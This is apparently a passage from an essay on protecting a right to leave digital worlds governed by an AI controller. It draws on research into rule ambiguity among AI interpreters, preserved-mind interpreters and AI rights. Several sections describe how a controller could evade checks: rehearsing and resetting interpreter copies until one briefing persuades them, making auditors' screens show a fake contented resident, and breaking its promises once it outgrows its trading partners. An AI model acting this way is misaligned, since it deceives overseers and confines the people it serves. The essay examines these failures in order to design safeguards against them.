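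A request to move to another settlement could reasonably take effect after ninety days. A request to die needs more care, because if it took effect automatically whenever a review failed to happen, a careless controller could let people die in a passing crisis without seeing a doctor. If the review deadline is missed, the case should instead go to an independent clinic at the controller's expense. The clinic would offer treatment and company, and would have to finish its assessment by a second fixed date. If it found that the person was competent and that her wish had lasted, the controller could no longer veto her request.

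In a digital world, the clause must also specify whose time is used to measure the wait. A controller that ran Ruth's mind at a thousand times normal speed could make a ninety-day wait feel like about 246 years. The simplest solution is to forbid the controller from changing her speed during a review and to count the days as she experiences them.

A rule that resolves doubt in favor of the person leaving needs a similar distinction. Doubt about what the clause means should always favor her, but doubt about her state of mind may justify a delay, though only for as long as waiting might resolve it.

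Careful drafting protects the right most when the controller is designed so that it must follow the text, because each fix to the wording then limits what the controller can do. If the controller can disregard the text, a precise clause mainly makes the breach easier to see.

### Testing the words on AI interpreters

He and colleagues tested whether they could make rules for AI systems less ambiguous. They took 56 principles from Claude's constitution, which Anthropic used in training the AI system, and rewrote them as rules. Five language models then judged whether real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations.

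The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If a share *p* of the interpreters answer yes and the rest answer no, the disagreement is

D = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. With five interpreters, a four-to-one split gives about 0.72.

The models mostly leaned toward broad readings, which dominated entirely for a rule about supporting life, liberty and personal security. This is a little worrying for exit, because a controller could cite life and security as reasons to confine someone and liberty as a reason to release her. However, the conversations were not about exit, and more capable systems have since replaced these models.

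One remedy was to tell every model to use the same interpretive strategy. He et al. adapted twelve strategies from legal practice, including a narrow reading that resembles literal interpretation and a broad one that follows purpose. On the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, the models were generally more consistent when given a strategy. Many strategies improved consistency on some rules, but only a few did so on a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit.

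The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. In one version, a small model proposed up to ten revisions at a time, and a larger model judged conversations under each of the twelve strategies. The program kept the revision that caused the least disagreement and repeated the process until the results stopped improving much. In a second version, the researchers trained the small model by rewarding it for agreement and penalizing large changes to the text. They measured the best revisions on 5,000 conversations they had set aside.

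| Original rule, shortened | Revised rule, shortened | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy and property | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize reducing global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
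| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize reducing them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Small edits removed most of the disagreement, and most of the seven people who compared the old and new versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But the first three rules, which had asked for respect or opposition, now only forbid violations, and that difference matters for exit. The same process might turn "respect everyone's right to leave" into "do not forbid anyone to leave". Interpreters would almost always agree about that rule, and Meliha's village would comply with it.

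Interpreters can be consistent and still miss what the rulemaker intended, as He and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that legislatures leave records that help later interpreters, while the makers of AI constitutions leave no comparable history. The bargainers could supply such a record by writing down how they would decide a few hundred hard cases, including a forty-year review and a copy that wakes up wanting to leave. A program could then look for wording that leads interpreters to agree with those answers and with one another.

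A low average can also hide dangerous cases. An average disagreement of 0.016 could mean that the interpreters split evenly in 1.6% of cases and agree in all the others. Ordinary users would seldom meet one of those cases, but a controller that wanted to keep Ruth could arrange for her case to be one of them. He and colleagues' theory therefore aims to reduce worst-case disagreement, although their experiments reduced the average.

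### Interpreters from before the controller's rule

To apply the clause as the bargainers meant it, someone has to know how they would judge the present. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how an institution might find out, by storing an AI system or an emulation of a human brain that held the original values. In a difficult case, the institution would start a completely reset version, give it the relevant information and ask for its judgment. Because of the reset, nothing since the system's creation could have changed its values, and digital error correction could preserve the stored version almost perfectly for millions of years.

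Consulting a mind from the year of the agreement would be a strong safeguard against slow redefinition. It would not have learned that "leaving" means moving to another district, and it would presumably be shocked by a forty-year review. But it would know nothing about the centuries since, so whoever informed it could influence its answer.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests starting several copies, informing them in different ways, letting some advise on how to inform the others, and having them all discuss the case. To remove random drift, an institution could also take a majority vote among many systems with slightly different backgrounds. When errors are independent, a majority of eleven copies that each have a 20% chance of being wrong will be wrong only about 1.2% of the time. But if all eleven read the same misleading account, they will probably make the same mistake, and their agreement will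 make the wrong answer look more reliable.

*AGI and Lock-in* treats it as a warning sign when a system endorses something that less-informed versions of itself strongly oppose. Perhaps the copies that have met Nadia and read her medical history would let her go, but those that have also read the controller's ten thousand pages would keep her. Those pages may contain a decisive fact or may only be persuasive. Either way, somebody on Nadia's side should be able to answer them before the copies vote.

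The proposal was meant for an institution that wants to preserve its own values, but a controller that wants to escape a promise could abuse it. The controller could privately start a copy of the interpreter, try one briefing after another, and reset the copy each time. If one briefing in 10,000 would persuade the interpreter to keep Nadia, a million attempts would find about a hundred that work. Nobody can rehearse a hearing before a human judge like this. Someone other than the controller would therefore have to hold the interpreters, Nadia would have to brief some of them herself, and all of them would have to be free to question her.

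An emulated bargainer who agreed to be woken for disputes might want to stop after the first few. If each reset erased her memory of saying so, she would be in the same position as the woman whom the controller wakes once a century. She needs a right to exit too, and the records of her earlier wakings should carry over to each new one.

Outsiders could publish a digital fingerprint of the original interpreter so anyone could detect a substitute. But a controller stronger than those outsiders could seize the original or ignore its answer. Preserved interpreters would be most useful to a controller that wants to know what it promised, because its own judgment may have drifted without its noticing.

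### Measuring whether people can leave

The preserved minds and everyone else would need accurate information about how the right works. The share of requests granted is a poor measure, as the controller's 100% score showed, and the average wait can also mislead. If five of ten applicants leave after a month and the other five are still waiting forty years later, the average wait among those who left is one month. The share of all applicants who left within a year is 50%, which gives a much better idea of what happened.

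| What to record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| First mentions of wanting to leave, as well as formal requests | People who give up before they apply | People who never consider leaving |
| Refusals, withdrawals and requests still open | Reviews that never end | Pressure to withdraw |
| Time from the first mention, including unfinished cases | Delay divided into small steps | Changes to a person's sense of time |
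| What leavers lost and what they live on afterward | Penalties under other names | Harm to people who stayed because of the cost |
| Who leaves, by wealth, health and length of residence | A right that only some people can use | Obstacles that affect everybody |

The last row is the kind of evidence that helped Mrs. Airey. Her counsel also told the court that Ireland granted fewer than a dozen separations in any year. That could have meant that few people wanted one, but all the petitioners had lawyers, which suggested that the cost deterred others.

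None of these records would count the 99 residents who, in the controller's second year, stopped asking to leave. To find out whether the controller had persuaded or frightened them, an auditor would need to compare them with people it had not influenced. The bargainers could provide that comparison group only by setting aside independent settlements at the start.

Without such settlements, auditors could still test the effect of moving away by offering a thousand randomly chosen residents a year outside, with a guaranteed right to return, and comparing them with a thousand who received no offer. If 12% of the first group chose to stay outside while 1% of the second asked to leave, most of the difference would come from something other than a settled preference for life inside. The cause might be ignorance, fear or the cost of travel, or residents might have made friends outside during the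 year.

Nobody should run such an experiment on requests to die, or treat more deaths as a success. For these requests, the useful measures are whether people received help, how long their reviews lasted, and whether they could speak openly about wanting to die without losing their freedom.

All measurement depends on evidence that the controller cannot fake. Residents could register their requests with an outside body at the same time as with the controller, and testers could pose as applicants to see how the controller treated them. In a digital world, though, an auditor may see only what the controller's computers display, and the controller could make them display a contented Ruth who does not exist. Auditors would need to inspect the computers directly, and a controller stronger than the auditors could refuse to let them. The refusal would at least be public, which would worry a controller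 that depended on outsiders' trust.

### What a controller gains from letting people go

A controller that gained from keeping its promise would need less supervision. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein make a similar argument about promises in the opposite direction, from people to AI systems. They argue that under present law, people and human-level AI systems with conflicting goals would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do better by disempowering the other, whatever the other did, although both would prefer peace.

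Salib and Goldstein doubt that people could end the conflict by promising not to shut the AI systems down arbitrarily. Such a right takes from one side roughly what it gives the other, and people cannot credibly promise to keep honoring it as AI capabilities grow. A grand non-aggression treaty would fail too, because after a breach there might be nobody left to sue. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. The two sides could then make many small trades that benefit both, and each would lose a great deal of future trade by attacking.

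The model clause looks much like the promise they distrust. The controller promises not to hinder people, receives nothing when someone leaves, and grows stronger every year. It may keep the promise while it is weak and break it once it is stronger.

Trade could give the controller a reason to keep letting people leave. Suppose those who have left sell it goods that it values at 2 a year, and would stop forever if it broke its promise. If there is a 1% chance each year that the trade ends anyway, the trade is worth about 200 to the controller in total (2 ÷ 0.01). Keeping Ruth by force might gain it 50, so it lets her go. But if its own abilities improve until the same goods are worth only 0.4 a year to it, the trade is worth about 40, and the controller does better by keeping her.

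Salib and Goldstein expect people to remain useful for longer than many assume, because of comparative advantage. A controller might build 100 machines or write 10 songs in an hour, while Ruth can build one machine or write one song. The controller is better at both, but each song it writes takes time in which it could build ten machines. Both would gain if the controller built machines and traded Ruth two of them for a song. But if the controller could use the energy that keeps Ruth alive to run another system that writes ten songs an hour, it would gain more by taking the energy than by trading.

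Exit is also harder to protect if Ruth's songs are valuable, because the controller has a reason to keep her close to make sure it gets them. It will let her go more readily if she can keep selling them from outside, so the bargainers should protect trade across the border as well as the right to cross it.

Nadia can't trade with the controller after she dies, so what it gains from honoring her request must come from other people. Newcomers may be more willing to enter a digital world if they have seen that others can leave it. Residents who trust the exit also have less reason to leave early or hide their despair. The controller would also save whatever it spends on Nadia, but bargainers should try to remove this gain, because a controller that profits from deaths has a reason to neglect people who need help. Any savings should go to something the controller does not value, and its reputation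 should depend as much on how well it cares for people in a crisis as on whether it honors requests to exit.

These gains are small for each person, so people would have to act together. On the same assumptions as before, a thousand free settlements that each bring the controller 0.01 a year are worth about 1,000 to it in total. If all of them would stop trading when it trapped one resident, the controller would lose more than it gained by keeping Nadia. But the settlements would have to learn what had happened to her, believe it, and accept losses of their own for a stranger. The threat would also stop working once the controller could do without them, so they should use it before then to obtain independent interpreters, inspections, and places to go that the controller does not own.
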